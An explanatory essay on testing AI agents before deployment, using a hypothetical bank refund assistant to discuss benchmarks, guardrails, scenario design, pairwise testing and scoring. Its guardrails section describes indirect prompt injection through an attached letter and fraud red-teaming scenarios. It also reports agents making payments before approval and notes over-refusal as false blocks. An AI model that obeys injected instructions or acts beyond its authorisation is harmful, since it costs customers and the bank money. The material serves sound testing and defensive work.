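# Testing AI systems before they are put into use: accuracy scenarios, guardrails and adversarial manipulation

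## What is tested before an AI system is put into use, and by whom

Before an organisation puts an AI system into use, it has to find out whether the system gives correct results in the situations where it will be used, and whether people can abuse it. This work borrows heavily from older practice in testing software, aircraft and fingerprint readers. *Fielding* means putting a system into real use by its intended users. The *system under test* is the whole product. For an application built on a language model, that includes the model and its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and permissions. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It needs other software to look up an account or make a payment, and a model that acts through such software is called an *agent*.

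A hypothetical bank wants an AI assistant for its call centre. When a customer calls about a charge, the assistant searches the bank's policy documents, looks up the customer's account and, if the policy allows it, issues a refund of up to $100. Larger refunds go to a human employee. An input filter checks what the caller says before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's replies before they reach the caller. The bank pays the model's developer for access, and the bank's own engineers built the rest of the system.

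### Why a model's score is not enough

The bank probably considered benchmark scores when it chose its model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare many models on the same work. The scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but they are weak evidence that the finished assistant will do its job, partly because the tasks differ from the bank's and the model is only one component of the product.

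The mismatch of tasks is a problem of *construct validity*, which is how well a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. For example, a model's score on graduate-level physics questions is little evidence of how well it handles refund disputes. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

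Models score lower on benchmarks closer to the bank's work. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulated a bank's customer support, with 698 internal documents and tools for changing accounts. The best model tested completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when the models were given the right documents and didn't have to search for them, the best result was only 39.7%. Models have improved since then, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses a later version of the test, lists a top score of 51.3%. That is about double the earlier 25.5%, but the top model still failed about half the tasks.

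In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) ran four recent models through 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts per model and task. Depending on the model, 34% to 55% of attempts passed in full when the agent worked from a single assignment, and 36.5% to 44% when a simulated colleague supplied information and changed instructions along the way. The kinds of failure matter more to the bank than these pass rates. In one task, the agents had to credit a customer for returned payments and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they subtracted the fees from the credit and then charged them again. Across the single-assignment tasks, the agents reached an acceptable main decision 574 times but did not complete the actions that should have followed in 173 of those cases. Some agents also made payments while approval was still pending. Checking only the agents' answers would have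 missed most of these failures.

Even a banking benchmark doesn't test the bank's own engineering. That includes the *harness*, the software that gives a model its context, carries out its tool calls and controls when it retries or stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks under a standard harness and 55.4% under its developer's own. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models under the standard harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment covering 52,168 runs, found that the ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark.

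Some of these differences may be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that swapping a coding agent's harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness unchanged. Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects, including a 14-point gap over two runs, but a single comparison cannot distinguish these from chance. The bank therefore has to test its own combination more than once, whether the published score came from a different harness or was partly chance.

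### Accuracy, guardrails and tampering

The bank tests the assistant's accuracy in its intended use to find out how often ordinary callers get the right refund in the right account. These callers forget dates, misname their accounts and ask about two charges at once.

Accuracy with honest callers reveals very little about whether the bank's *guardrails* will hold against a caller who sets out to cheat. Guardrails are the rules on what the assistant may output or do, and the mechanisms that enforce them, such as the two filters and the refund limit. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) takes the simulated bank from *τ-Knowledge* and replaces the honest customer with a fraudster. In some scenarios, the caller makes a request that would be fine on its own, but something they admitted earlier in the conversation should rule it out. Four agents handled between 49% and 65% of the 107 attack scenarios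 safely. These results are preliminary. Each agent had one attempt per scenario, and a language model graded the transcripts without a separate check on what had happened to the accounts, so the order of the four agents means little. Still, a bank would not want to put any of them into use on these figures.

Refusing more requests can reduce successful attacks, but an assistant that refused every request would be useless, even though it would lose no money to fraud. The bank therefore has to count *false blocks*, which are permitted requests that a guardrail refuses or stops, alongside successful attacks. Pai and Xian plan to report the two separately for this reason, although their first results cover only the attacks.

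In all of these cases the assistant itself is intact, whereas tampering means that somebody has altered one of its parts. An employee with access to the document store might rewrite the refund policy, which the assistant would then follow perfectly, or a compromised account tool might return false balances. Designers of biometric systems, which recognise people by fingerprints, faces or other bodily traits, met this problem earlier. The National Research Council's *Engineering Biometric Systems* (2010) describes how an attacker could get into a laptop with a fingerprint lock by replacing the genuine sensor with a compromised one.

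The same book explains why testing each part separately is not enough, even when nobody intends harm. A better face detector can make a face-recognition system worse, because it finds more faces at odd angles and passes these poor images to the matching software. Engineers learn the effect of a new component only by installing it and testing the whole system.

*Indirect prompt injection*, also called agent hijacking, is a common type of attack that falls between defeating guardrails and tampering. An attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads, such as a letter attached to a disputed charge, to divert the system from its user's task. The letter arrives through a normal channel, but it can have much the same effect as a forged policy.

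### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

The official US name for all these checks together is TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. People use the four words loosely, but *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes them as follows.

Evaluation is the broadest term. It means using a documented method to find out whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. When the bank compares three suppliers' assistants, it is evaluating them, and it may use interviews and surveys as well as measurements. Testing is one method of evaluation. It follows a strict, repeatable procedure that produces a measurement, as when the bank asks the assistant 500 refund questions and counts the correct answers.

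Verification and validation are both kinds of evaluation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. If the specification requires every refund above $100 to go to an employee, the bank can test this by requesting refunds of $99, $100 and $101. Validation checks whether the system meets the needs of a specific intended use, so the tester has to know the user and the setting.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification applies the limit to each refund, and the assistant pays one caller four refunds of $90 in a single call. The assistant has followed the specification. But if the bank wanted to cap the total a caller can get without human review, the specification was wrong, and checking the assistant against it could not have exposed the error.

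The definitions are still open to revision. In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing assessments, and requested comments on all four terms.

A *red team* consists of people or programs that attack a system with its owner's consent in order to find its failures. NIST notes that some common uses of the term in AI conflict with each other and with usage in other fields. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, defines red teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. ItLists red teaming as a subset of AI TEVV, which also includes NIST's ARIA pilot, and AI TEVV as a part of ordinary software TEVV. This definition is narrow because "third-party" excludes a bank's own security staff attacking the bank's own assistant.

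They argue that organisations should extend their existing testing rather than build a parallel process for AI, because the supposedly new problems of AI already existed in conventional software. In 1986, an error in the order of operations in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Car-braking software already had to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Conventional programs can also behave unpredictably, and changing a few bytes of input has given attackers control of a widely used web server.

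This seems right as advice on organisation but is less helpful on technique, as Spring and Bawa partly concede when they allow for differences in tools and implementation. NIST's outline lists some of the difficulties. Testers of conventional software often split a system into units, test each one and then test the connections between them, but this is hard when a model's behaviour unpredictably affects every other part. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models. Testing therefore mostly provides evidence about how often a system behaves in a given way.

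### Origins in defence and biometrics

Armed forces have long tested separately whether a machine meets its specification and whether people can do their jobs with it. The US Air Force set up its Test Center in 1951 to bring scattered testing under one organisation, make the procedures consistent and reduce accidents. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes the process that grew from this. *Developmental testing* runs during design and covers components, their integration and compliance with the technical requirements. In *operational testing*, representative personnel then use the system under conditions as close as possible to combat, and testers measure whether they can accomplish the mission. A system that fails goes back to the engineers, and one that passes operational testing is cleared for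 fielding.

The comparison with verification and validation is rough but useful. Even if the bank's engineers showed that every tool call works and every filter responds, the assistant might still fail with an upset caller on a bad line.

In the committee's view, the clean break between the two phases does not carry over to AI. Fielded models will certainly meet conditions that their training data did not contain, and developers keep retraining them, so testing has to continue through development and after release. The committee concluded that a process that had worked for most Air Force weapons for 70 years does not work for AI.

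A second distinction, based on how closely a test resembles real use, comes from biometrics. NIST began working in that field in the late 1960s, when it started evaluating automated fingerprint identification, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. In 2000, Phillips, Martin and two other NIST researchers described three types of evaluation in *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems*.

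A *technology evaluation* compares algorithms on the same stored data. In the FERET tests of face recognition, which ran from September 1996 to March 1997, research groups developed their systems on one set of images and then processed 3,816 images that the organisers had held back. The easiest category used photographs taken on the same day under the same lighting, and the hardest used pairs taken at least a year and a half apart. Lighting and elapsed time both significantly affected the results.

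A *scenario evaluation* tests a complete system, including its sensor, in a model of the intended application, such as controlling entry to a secure room. It shows whether the technology is mature enough for that class of use. The realism makes the test less repeatable, because testers can only approximate the same conditions a second time. An *operational evaluation* is narrower still and measures, for example, how well system X verifies the identity of people entering building Y.

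For the bank, a model's score on a public benchmark is a technology evaluation. *Bank-World* and *FraudBench* are closer to scenario evaluations, since the agents act on accounts and deal with simulated people, but they use a different bank's tools and policies. The bank runs its own scenario evaluation when staff play callers and use the complete assistant. An operational evaluation requires the bank's assistant to handle real calls, with the bank's own employees taking over the difficult ones. Each type of evaluation costs more than the one before it and is more directly relevant to the bank's decision.

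### The people who test and the person who decides

No single party knows enough to do all this. NIST notes that a model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the requirements and the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. The example has two developers, the company that trained the model and the engineers who built the assistant around it. Both should test as they go, and the engineers will find most faults first because they work with the assistant every day.

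They should not be the only testers. Phillips and colleagues wanted an independent party to design the evaluation, collect the data, run the test and analyse the results, using data new to the system. Otherwise, they argued, the test measures only the ability to tune a system to a particular data set. These testers may come from an outside firm or another department of the bank, as long as their judgement does not depend on the project's success.

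Subject experts know what a correct result is. At the bank these are call-centre supervisors, fraud investigators and whoever is responsible for the refund policy. They help write the *scenarios*, each of which describes a situation in which the system is used, including the user, goal, conditions and criteria for success. Testers turn each scenario into *test cases*, each with one concrete input, a starting state and a rule for judging the result. The experts also supply or check the *reference answers*, the results that count as correct. This takes care. For *τ-Knowledge*, for example, two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked every expected outcome and worked through at least one valid solution to each task by hand.

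Security staff begin with a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack and with what access, skill and aim. They know who can edit the document store and which accounts the assistant's tools run under, which the people who wrote the assistant's instructions may never have asked about. Judging by the services CISA offers, their usual methods are penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in), scanning for known vulnerabilities and checking configurations. NIST gives a security test of the model alone as an example of a badly chosen objective, because it leaves out the infrastructure around the model.

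Finally, somebody has to decide whether to release the system. In the Air Force process, the programme office writes a master plan that sets the thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. At the bank, the decision might fall to the executive in charge of the call centre, who is responsible for the losses and for any legal duty to test. She can release the assistant, send it back, or release it with less authority, for instance without the power to issue refunds. She will want the thresholds in writing before the results come in, because people who have already seen a score of 94% can easily agree that 94% was the threshold they intended.

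## Turning intended uses into test scenarios

A threshold of 94% can't be interpreted until the bank decides which calls it applies to. In the project plan, the bank's managers wrote only that the assistant will handle refund calls, which is too vague to test. The testers have to work out who calls, what the callers want, what can go wrong and what counts as a good outcome. Then they have to pick a few hundred specific calls from the enormous number possible.

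### What the bank wants to find out

The TEVV-Athlon framework, NIST's draft method for designing assessments, has four stages. An organisation writes down what it wants to learn (articulate and organise), builds an assessment to match (define and construct), carries it out (apply and measure), and questions the results before relying on them (synthesise and interrogate). The risk consultant Marks (2026) points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that there is no standard list of tests. The organisation chooses its measurements only after it has set its objectives.

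NIST calls the resulting assessment a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of *events* and *tools* that produce data on *blocks*, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. If the bank wants to measure whether callers get the right refund, an event might be a day on which employees play callers. A tool might be a program that compares account balances before and after each call. One block might cover the payments and another what the assistant tells callers about them.

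The framework is mainly useful for stopping a team from starting with whatever tests it already has. It is too general to help in choosing between one refund call and another. Marks also reports that the draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. This gives the bank another reason to use test cases that the engineers haven't seen.

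### From experts' use cases to 107 scenarios

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, May 2026) describes a more detailed method, which a team from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University used to turn bankers' accounts of their own AI projects into scenarios. The team complained that evaluators rarely explain where their scenarios come from, so nobody can tell whether two evaluations are comparable.

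The researchers began with a one-page worksheet with six entries: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts, and the measures of performance. The entry for users separates direct users, who operate the system, from indirect users, who are affected by its results. The expected impacts must include negative ones. The researchers tried the worksheet out with experts in healthcare, online content moderation and intelligence analysis before applying it to finance.

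The use case for the bank's assistant is answering calls about disputed charges and refunding up to $100. Callers are the direct users, and indirect users include the employees who take over difficult calls and the merchants whose charges the bank reverses. The bank wants shorter waits and correct refunds, and it risks paying the wrong person, turning away someone who is owed money, or revealing account details. It might measure the share of calls that end correctly, the money lost per thousand calls, and the number of people who call back about the same charge. The goals of shorter waits and correct refunds can conflict, because an assistant can shorten calls by leaving disputes unresolved.

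Choong and colleagues then interviewed 17 experts from US financial services, some of them from the country's five largest financial institutions. Each meeting lasted about an hour and included two to four experts from the same organisation, who had received the worksheet in advance. The researchers asked for their "top" uses of AI and deliberately left "top" undefined. The experts mostly chose uses that promised large gains in productivity.

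Six use cases came out of these conversations: cyber defence, helping software developers, collecting and summarising financial-crime cases, preparing the suspicious activity reports that banks file with the authorities, drafting credit memos, and supporting call-centre staff. In all six, AI helps the organisation's own employees. The experts said their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers, which may explain why they chose internal uses, though they may also have been reluctant to discuss products that customers see.

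This limits how much the bank can reuse from the published call-centre scenarios. In one of them, AI helps an employee resolve a disputed transaction. The bank's assistant talks to the customer itself, so the caller is the direct user and no employee can catch a wrong answer before it leads to a payment. A tester who copied the scenario unchanged would be testing a safer product than the bank's.

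The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to expand the six use cases in three stages. First, the model wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, and people checked that each was realistic and different from the others. Then it added users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures for the approved titles, using NIST's list of generative-AI risks as a reference. Finally, it wrote a *narrative*, a concrete story of someone using the system, and an objective for the evaluators, who were red teams in this project. People reviewed the output after every stage and adjusted the prompts where necessary. Two members of the team checked all 107 scenarios.

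Reviewing in stages saves work because a reviewer who rejects a bad title doesn't have to read the three paragraphs that would have followed. It also keeps an early misunderstanding from spreading into the risks and the narrative.

The team also wrote a rubric with eight categories for deciding whether a scenario is ready to use. The categories include whether the narrative gives testers enough context, what the scenario assumes about an attacker's skill and motives, and how anyone would recognise success. The researchers have not yet formally tested the rubric with experts, and they leave open whether all eight categories should count equally. The rubric also needs some editing, because the guiding questions for the quality of the red-team objective repeat, word for word, questions about the use case's title and sector.

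The project shows that a small team can carry out the whole process, from interview to finished scenario. It did not measure whether these scenarios find more faults than scenarios written in other ways.

### Scenarios from a formal description of the domain

Choong and colleagues rely on reviewers to notice when a scenario makes no sense. A computer can do part of this job if somebody first writes an *ontology*, a machine-readable description of the concepts in a domain, the relationships between them, and the rules about which combinations are possible. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) uses an ontology to generate scenarios and illustrates the method with a hypothetical chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak.

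One method for generating test scenarios starts with an existing ontology of infectious diseases, which has more than 800 classes of concept, and adds facts from a real outbreak in 2019, such as the number of cases and the availability of vaccine. Under one rule, a person can become immune only through vaccination or infection. If a generated scenario describes somebody who is immune but unvaccinated and never exposed to measles, the software detects the contradiction and discards the scenario before an expert has to read it.

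The bank could write similar rules. A refund needs a charge that has already gone through, and no card can have charges dated before the bank issued it. But the rules should apply only to the facts in the bank's records and not to what callers say about them. Real callers insist that they cancelled a card two years ago and used it last week, and the assistant has to cope. (An account tool that somebody has tampered with can also return impossible facts, which later tests have to imitate on purpose.)

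The same method can turn a vague requirement into criteria that a tester can check. Hollek and colleagues break down "Do not increase transmission risk" into *acceptance criteria*, each of which a tester can answer with yes, no or "cannot be determined" after reading a single response. One criterion is that the chatbot must ask about vaccination if it doesn't know whether the person is vaccinated. The tester then asks whether it is safe to take the bus, and the chatbot fails if it says yes without asking. For the bank, "pay refunds correctly" might become "the assistant confirms which charge the caller means before it pays".

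Experts give each criterion a weight according to how bad a failure would be. *Coverage* is the combined weight of the criteria that testers have judged at least once, divided by the combined weight of all of them:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{judged}} w(a)}{\sum_{\text{all}} w(a)}$$

Here $w(a)$ is the weight of criterion $a$. If the bank has four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and has judged the first and last, it has covered half the criteria but 60% of the weight.

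Hollek and colleagues insist on reporting coverage separately from the pass rate, because a system can pass every test it is given while most of the criteria go untested. Their measure of coverage is still lenient, since a criterion counts as covered after one test, even if the verdict is "cannot be determined". Coverage is also a share of the bank's own list of criteria, so the bank could raise it by deleting a difficult one. They therefore allow comparisons only between evaluations that use the same declared list.

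### What a model leaves out

A model that writes test scenarios will leave out whatever it doesn't know or think of. Human review only partly makes up for this, because a reviewer who reads 20 proposed scenarios can easily spot a silly one but has to rely on memory to notice that another is missing. If the same model also runs the assistant, the missing scenarios may well be ones the assistant handles badly.

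The best evidence comes from Tuan and Sanyal's *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). They compiled 125 legal requirements from primary sources, 25 for each of five combinations of industry and country, covering finance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote sets of 30 scenarios under four conditions. In the simplest condition, the model received only the agent's role and the industry. The other three each added one input, which was either a grid of invented characters and scenario types, passages of text from an ontology, or the structured ontology itself.

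| What the model received | Legal requirements covered |
|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% |
| Invented characters and scenario types | 33% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% |
| The structured ontology | 48% |

Even the best condition left out more than half the requirements. Its lead was statistically significant only over the invented characters, so the study is weak support for building an ontology when a plain prompt might do. However, the researchers withheld 30% of the ontology's rules from the model to keep the test fair, and 30 scenarios for 25 requirements left little room for repetition. Larger sets would presumably cover more.

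The result for invented characters is a warning that scenarios can look varied without testing different rules. If testers ask a model for an angry caller, a confused caller and a caller in a hurry, the scenarios may all concern the same two rules.

Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold. Depending on the condition, the scenario sets contained a suitable test for 55% to 64% of the faults, and running the tests revealed 40% to 57%. The ontology gave no significant advantage here and scored lowest on both measures.

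These figures may be biased because Tuan founded the company that makes the platform under study and designed both the ontology and the list of legal requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged which requirements its own scenarios covered. But any bias would more likely inflate coverage than reduce it, so it doesn't weaken the objection to model-written scenarios. With the same judge and the full ontology, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 2.5 72B did worse, covering 40% and 30% of the requirements.

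The methods did not all miss the same topics. For Vietnamese banking, the scenarios written from passages of text covered customer identity checks and lending limits, which the ontology-based scenarios missed. Only the ontology-based scenarios covered the reporting of cash transactions and the detection of customers who split payments to avoid that reporting. A bank with the resources should therefore use more than one method and pool the results.

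A list that doesn't come from the model is more important. Tuan and Sanyal could measure the gaps only because they had consulted the statutes. The bank can do the same with its refund policy, complaints and records of past fraud, marking each rule or incident that no scenario covers. Before supervisors see the model's suggestions, the bank should also ask them to write down ten calls they would worry about.

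Some test scenarios depend on local knowledge. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. They ran it in *shadow mode*, meaning that it processed real inputs but its outputs had no effect. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches, because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents and other marks from Vietnamese names. Somebody who works with such names every day might have thought to test this, but a general prompt about compliance probably wouldn't have produced the scenario.

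### From a story to a test case

A narrative still leaves out many details. In "a caller disputes a charge", the charge could be for a $4 coffee or a $4,000 holiday. Engineers who test automated cars therefore describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* describes the situation in words, such as another car cutting in ahead of the automated one on a motorway. A *logical scenario* gives a range for each quantity, such as a speed of 80 to 130 km/h and a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A *concrete scenario* fixes every quantity, for instance at 110 km/h and 12 metres, so that a simulator can run it.

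The bank can treat its own scenarios the same way. The amount might range from $1 to $500, the age of the charge from 0 to 120 days, and the number of earlier refunds in the call from none to four. This method doesn't work for language, because there is no scale from clear to muddled explanations on which a tester could pick a midpoint. The bank needs real examples of how people describe their problems, preferably from recorded calls.

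Here is one complete scenario for the assistant, using a corrected version of the refund rule that applies the $100 limit to the whole call instead of to each payment.

- User: an account holder who has passed the identity check. She is in a hurry and unsure of dates.
- Goal: to get back the second of two identical parking charges.
- Conditions: both charges have gone through, the policy allows refunds of duplicates for 60 days, and all the tools work. The caller may already have received another refund in the same call.
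- Success: the assistant finds the right charges despite the wrong date, confirms them with the caller and refunds one of them once. If the refund would take the call's total above $100, it pays nothing and passes the call to an employee. Either way, the caller learns what will happen next.

Testers can derive many test cases from this. The two below have the same opening and differ in only one fact.

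| | Test case 1 | Test case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Two charges of $42.50 from one car park, four minutes apart on Tuesday 3 March; no refunds so far in this call | The same two charges; the assistant has already refunded $70 for something else in this call |
| Input | The caller says that the car park charged her twice on Thursday and that she wants one payment back | The same |
| Rule for judging | Pass if the assistant confirms the Tuesday charges with her, the account then shows exactly one new credit of $42.50, and nothing else in it has changed | Pass if the account shows no new credit, an employee receives the call with details of both charges, and the caller knows that a person is taking over |

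In test case 2 only the total of $112.50 breaks the limit, so an assistant that checks each payment separately will pass test case 1 and fail test case 2. Keeping everything else the same makes the cause of the failure easy to find.

Tuan and Sanyal's procedure creates at least two scenarios for each regulation, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. Rules with numerical limits deserve extra cases, and the procedure adds them just above and just below each limit.

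### How many combinations are enough

The test cases above vary one condition, but the assistant's behaviour depends on several at once. The bank's testers might settle on these six:

| Condition | First value | Middle value | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's identity | Confirmed at once | Confirmed on the second try | Not confirmed |
| Amount of the charge | Under $100 | Exactly $100 | Over $100 |
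| Caller's description | Correct | Wrong date | Two charges mixed up |
| Refund policy | Allows the refund | Forbids it | Doesn't mention the situation |
| Earlier refunds in the call | None | One | Several |
| Account tool | Answers normally | Answers late | Doesn't answer |

Six conditions with three values each give $3^6 = 729$ combinations. The bank could perhaps run them all in simulation, but people would first have to work out 729 reference answers, and a seventh condition with three values would raise that number to 2,187.

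*Pairwise testing* is an old shortcut from software engineering. Many faults appear whenever one or two conditions have particular values, whatever the others are. Testers therefore choose a small set of cases in which every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of every other condition. Six conditions with three values each form 15 pairs of conditions, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 135 combinations to cover. Each test case covers 15 of them. The smallest possible set has 12 cases rather than nine, because with six conditions some combinations have to occur more than once.

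A set of 13 cases is easy to write out by hand. In case 1, every condition takes its last value. In each of the next six cases, a different condition takes its last value, the condition below it in the table takes its middle value, and the other four take their first. When the account tool, at the bottom of the table, takes its last value, the condition at the top takes its middle value. The final six cases follow the same pattern with first and middle values swapped.

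Running 13 cases instead of 729 takes much less work, but it can miss some faults. Suppose the assistant requests a refund and the account tool doesn't respond. The assistant checks its record of the call to see whether the payment went through, finds a refund it made ten minutes earlier and mistakes it for the new one. It tells the caller that her money is on its way, but she never gets it. This fault occurs only when the policy allows the refund, there has been one earlier refund and the tool doesn't respond, and none of the 13 cases combines all three conditions.

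Any set of 13 cases would miss some combinations of three values. The six conditions have 540 such combinations, and each case contains 20, so 13 cases can cover at most 260. Covering all 540 takes at least 27 cases. That is still manageable, so the bank might cover every combination of three for the conditions that determine whether money moves and cover only pairs elsewhere.

A test case can also count as covering a pair of conditions without testing them together. Only case 1 combines a charge over $100 with an account tool that doesn't respond. But the caller's identity isn't confirmed in case 1, so an assistant that behaves correctly ends the call before the amount or the tool matters. Testing failed identity checks separately and building the main set from callers who pass fixes this.

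Pairwise testing also misses any value that nobody listed, such as a name with Vietnamese accents. It doesn't cover the order of events unless the testers make order one of the conditions. Because results vary between runs, passing each of 13 cases once is weak evidence, even for the pairs those cases contain.

### How often each situation occurs

A pairwise set gives everyday calls and bizarre ones the same weight. To find out how the assistant will do over a month of real calls, the bank needs an *operational profile*, an estimate of how often each kind of situation will occur.

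The calls that employees handle now are the natural source. The bank might draw 2,000 of them at random from a full year, to include Christmas shopping and the weeks when annual fees fall due. Two people independently label each call with a situation from the scenario list or "none of these". The calls labeled "none of these" are worth reading closely because each involves a situation that both the experts and the model overlooked.

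If 12 of the 2,000 callers asked about two charges and also named the wrong account, the estimated share of such calls is 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 1%. A situation that never turned up in the sample could still make up as much as 0.15% of calls, or 150 out of 100,000 calls a month.

When a combination is too rare to count directly, the bank can estimate its frequency by multiplying shares. If 40% of callers dispute a charge, 15% of those ask about two charges, and 10% of *those* name the wrong account, the result is again 0.6%. The bank has to measure each share within the previous group. Callers who ask about two charges probably name the wrong account more often than other callers do, so using the figure for all callers would make the combination look rarer than it is.

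Old calls are an imperfect guide to how callers will behave with the assistant, because people talk differently to a machine. Some will ask for a human at once, and others will try things they would be embarrassed to try on a person. The profile is therefore provisional until the bank has observed the assistant with real callers.

Picking test cases strictly in proportion to the profile would be a mistake, because rare situations can cost more overall than common ones. A sample of 500 cases drawn that way has a 61% chance of missing a situation that occurs in one call in a thousand. If that situation is a thief who has passed the identity check with stolen details, and the average loss is $4,000, it costs the bank an average of $4 for every call it receives. Wrong dates might occur in 10% of calls and take up $15 of an employee's time each, for an average of only $1.50 per call received.

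The bank might reasonably use 50 of its 500 test cases for the thief scenario, a hundred times the proportional share, and correct for this when it calculates an overall score. Fifty is not too many, because even if the assistant handled all of them correctly, its true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 6%.

Fraud also makes the frequencies unreliable, because a fraudster who discovers that a rare combination works will soon call back to use it again, while honest callers run into it only by bad luck.

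## Scoring accuracy and knowing how far to trust the score

Suppose the bank runs 400 test cases and the assistant gets 372 of them right. That is 93%, and the executive who decides on release asked for at least 90%. The score may be wrong, because the program, person or other model that marked the results can make mistakes. The bank also wants to know how well the assistant will handle next month's callers, whose problems won't be the ones in the 400 cases.

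### Reference answers and account checks

The simplest way to mark a result is to compare it with a reference answer. If a caller asks how much money she will get back, a program can check whether the assistant said $42.50. This suits questions with one right answer and few ways of writing it, though a program can misread even an amount of money. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which models apply written policies to individual cases. In one tax benchmark, the scoring program deleted the decimal point from $259,487.13, read the answer as almost $26 million and rejected it. Correcting the program, without changing the models' answers or the reference answers, raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

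Reference answers can be wrong too. In another tax benchmark, the form tells the taxpayer to enter zero if one subtraction comes out negative. The program that produced the reference answers skipped this step, so in one case it gave a refund of $387 where the form's rule led to a tax bill of $703. Applying the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Running the faulty program again would have repeated its mistakes, so somebody at the bank should work out a sample of the reference answers by hand from the refund policy.

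For payments, the bank can compare the account before and after the call and ignore what the assistant says. This would catch the agents in *Bank-World* that reached the right decision and then failed to carry it out. But a check covers only what its author thought to include. In one office task that Xiao and Cai examined, the agent had to tell managers what some equipment cost and whether their budgets would cover it. The scoring program checked only for the totals, so it gave full marks to replies that got the budget question backwards.

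Checks can also be too strict. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software, and found that 15.3% were wrong verdicts. Usually the checker had rejected an acceptable result; in the rest, the task was broken. Checks on database records were the most accurate, with no wrong verdicts among 24 failures. In one benchmark that relied partly on matching written answers, 5 of 23 failures were wrongly rejected results.

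If 15% of the bank's 28 failures were also mistakes, correcting those four would raise the score to 94%. But Dong and colleagues checked only recorded failures, so their audit can't show how many recorded successes were wrong. If 2% of the bank's 372 passes are wrong, correcting those seven as well would lower the score to about 92%. The bank should therefore review a random sample of the passes as well as every failure.

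Scoring also needs a rule for cases that produce no result. Xiao and Cai found a question-answering benchmark whose scoring program dropped unanswered questions from the total instead of counting them as wrong. If the software had crashed in 20 of the bank's 28 failures, the same mistake would raise the score from 93% (372 out of 400) to 97.9% (372 out of 380).

Customer service tests have these problems too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* (2024), a simulation of customer support, because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Without those tasks, measured accuracy rose considerably.

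### Rubrics and agreement between people

A program can't easily tell whether the assistant explained a refusal clearly, so the bank needs a *rubric*, a written description of what earns each mark, and people who know the policy well enough to apply the rubric. A supervisor might give 0 if the caller would hang up with the wrong idea of what happens next, 1 if the explanation is right but incomplete, and 2 if it is right and complete.

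Two supervisors should grade the same transcripts without seeing each other's marks. The share on which they agree is a flattering measure, because if nearly every answer is good, two people will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of transcripts on which the two supervisors agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose each supervisor passes 180 of 200 transcripts and they agree on 184, or 92%. By chance they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. Kappa is this low because they disagreed about 16 of the 28 transcripts that at least one of them failed.

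*Krippendorff's alpha* does a similar job for larger groups of graders, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used it on ratings of code and of the notes programmers write about it. In one set, six people rated how well 400 short messages described and explained changes to a program. On nearly half the messages, their ratings were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4, and alpha within that group was only 0.24 to 0.40.

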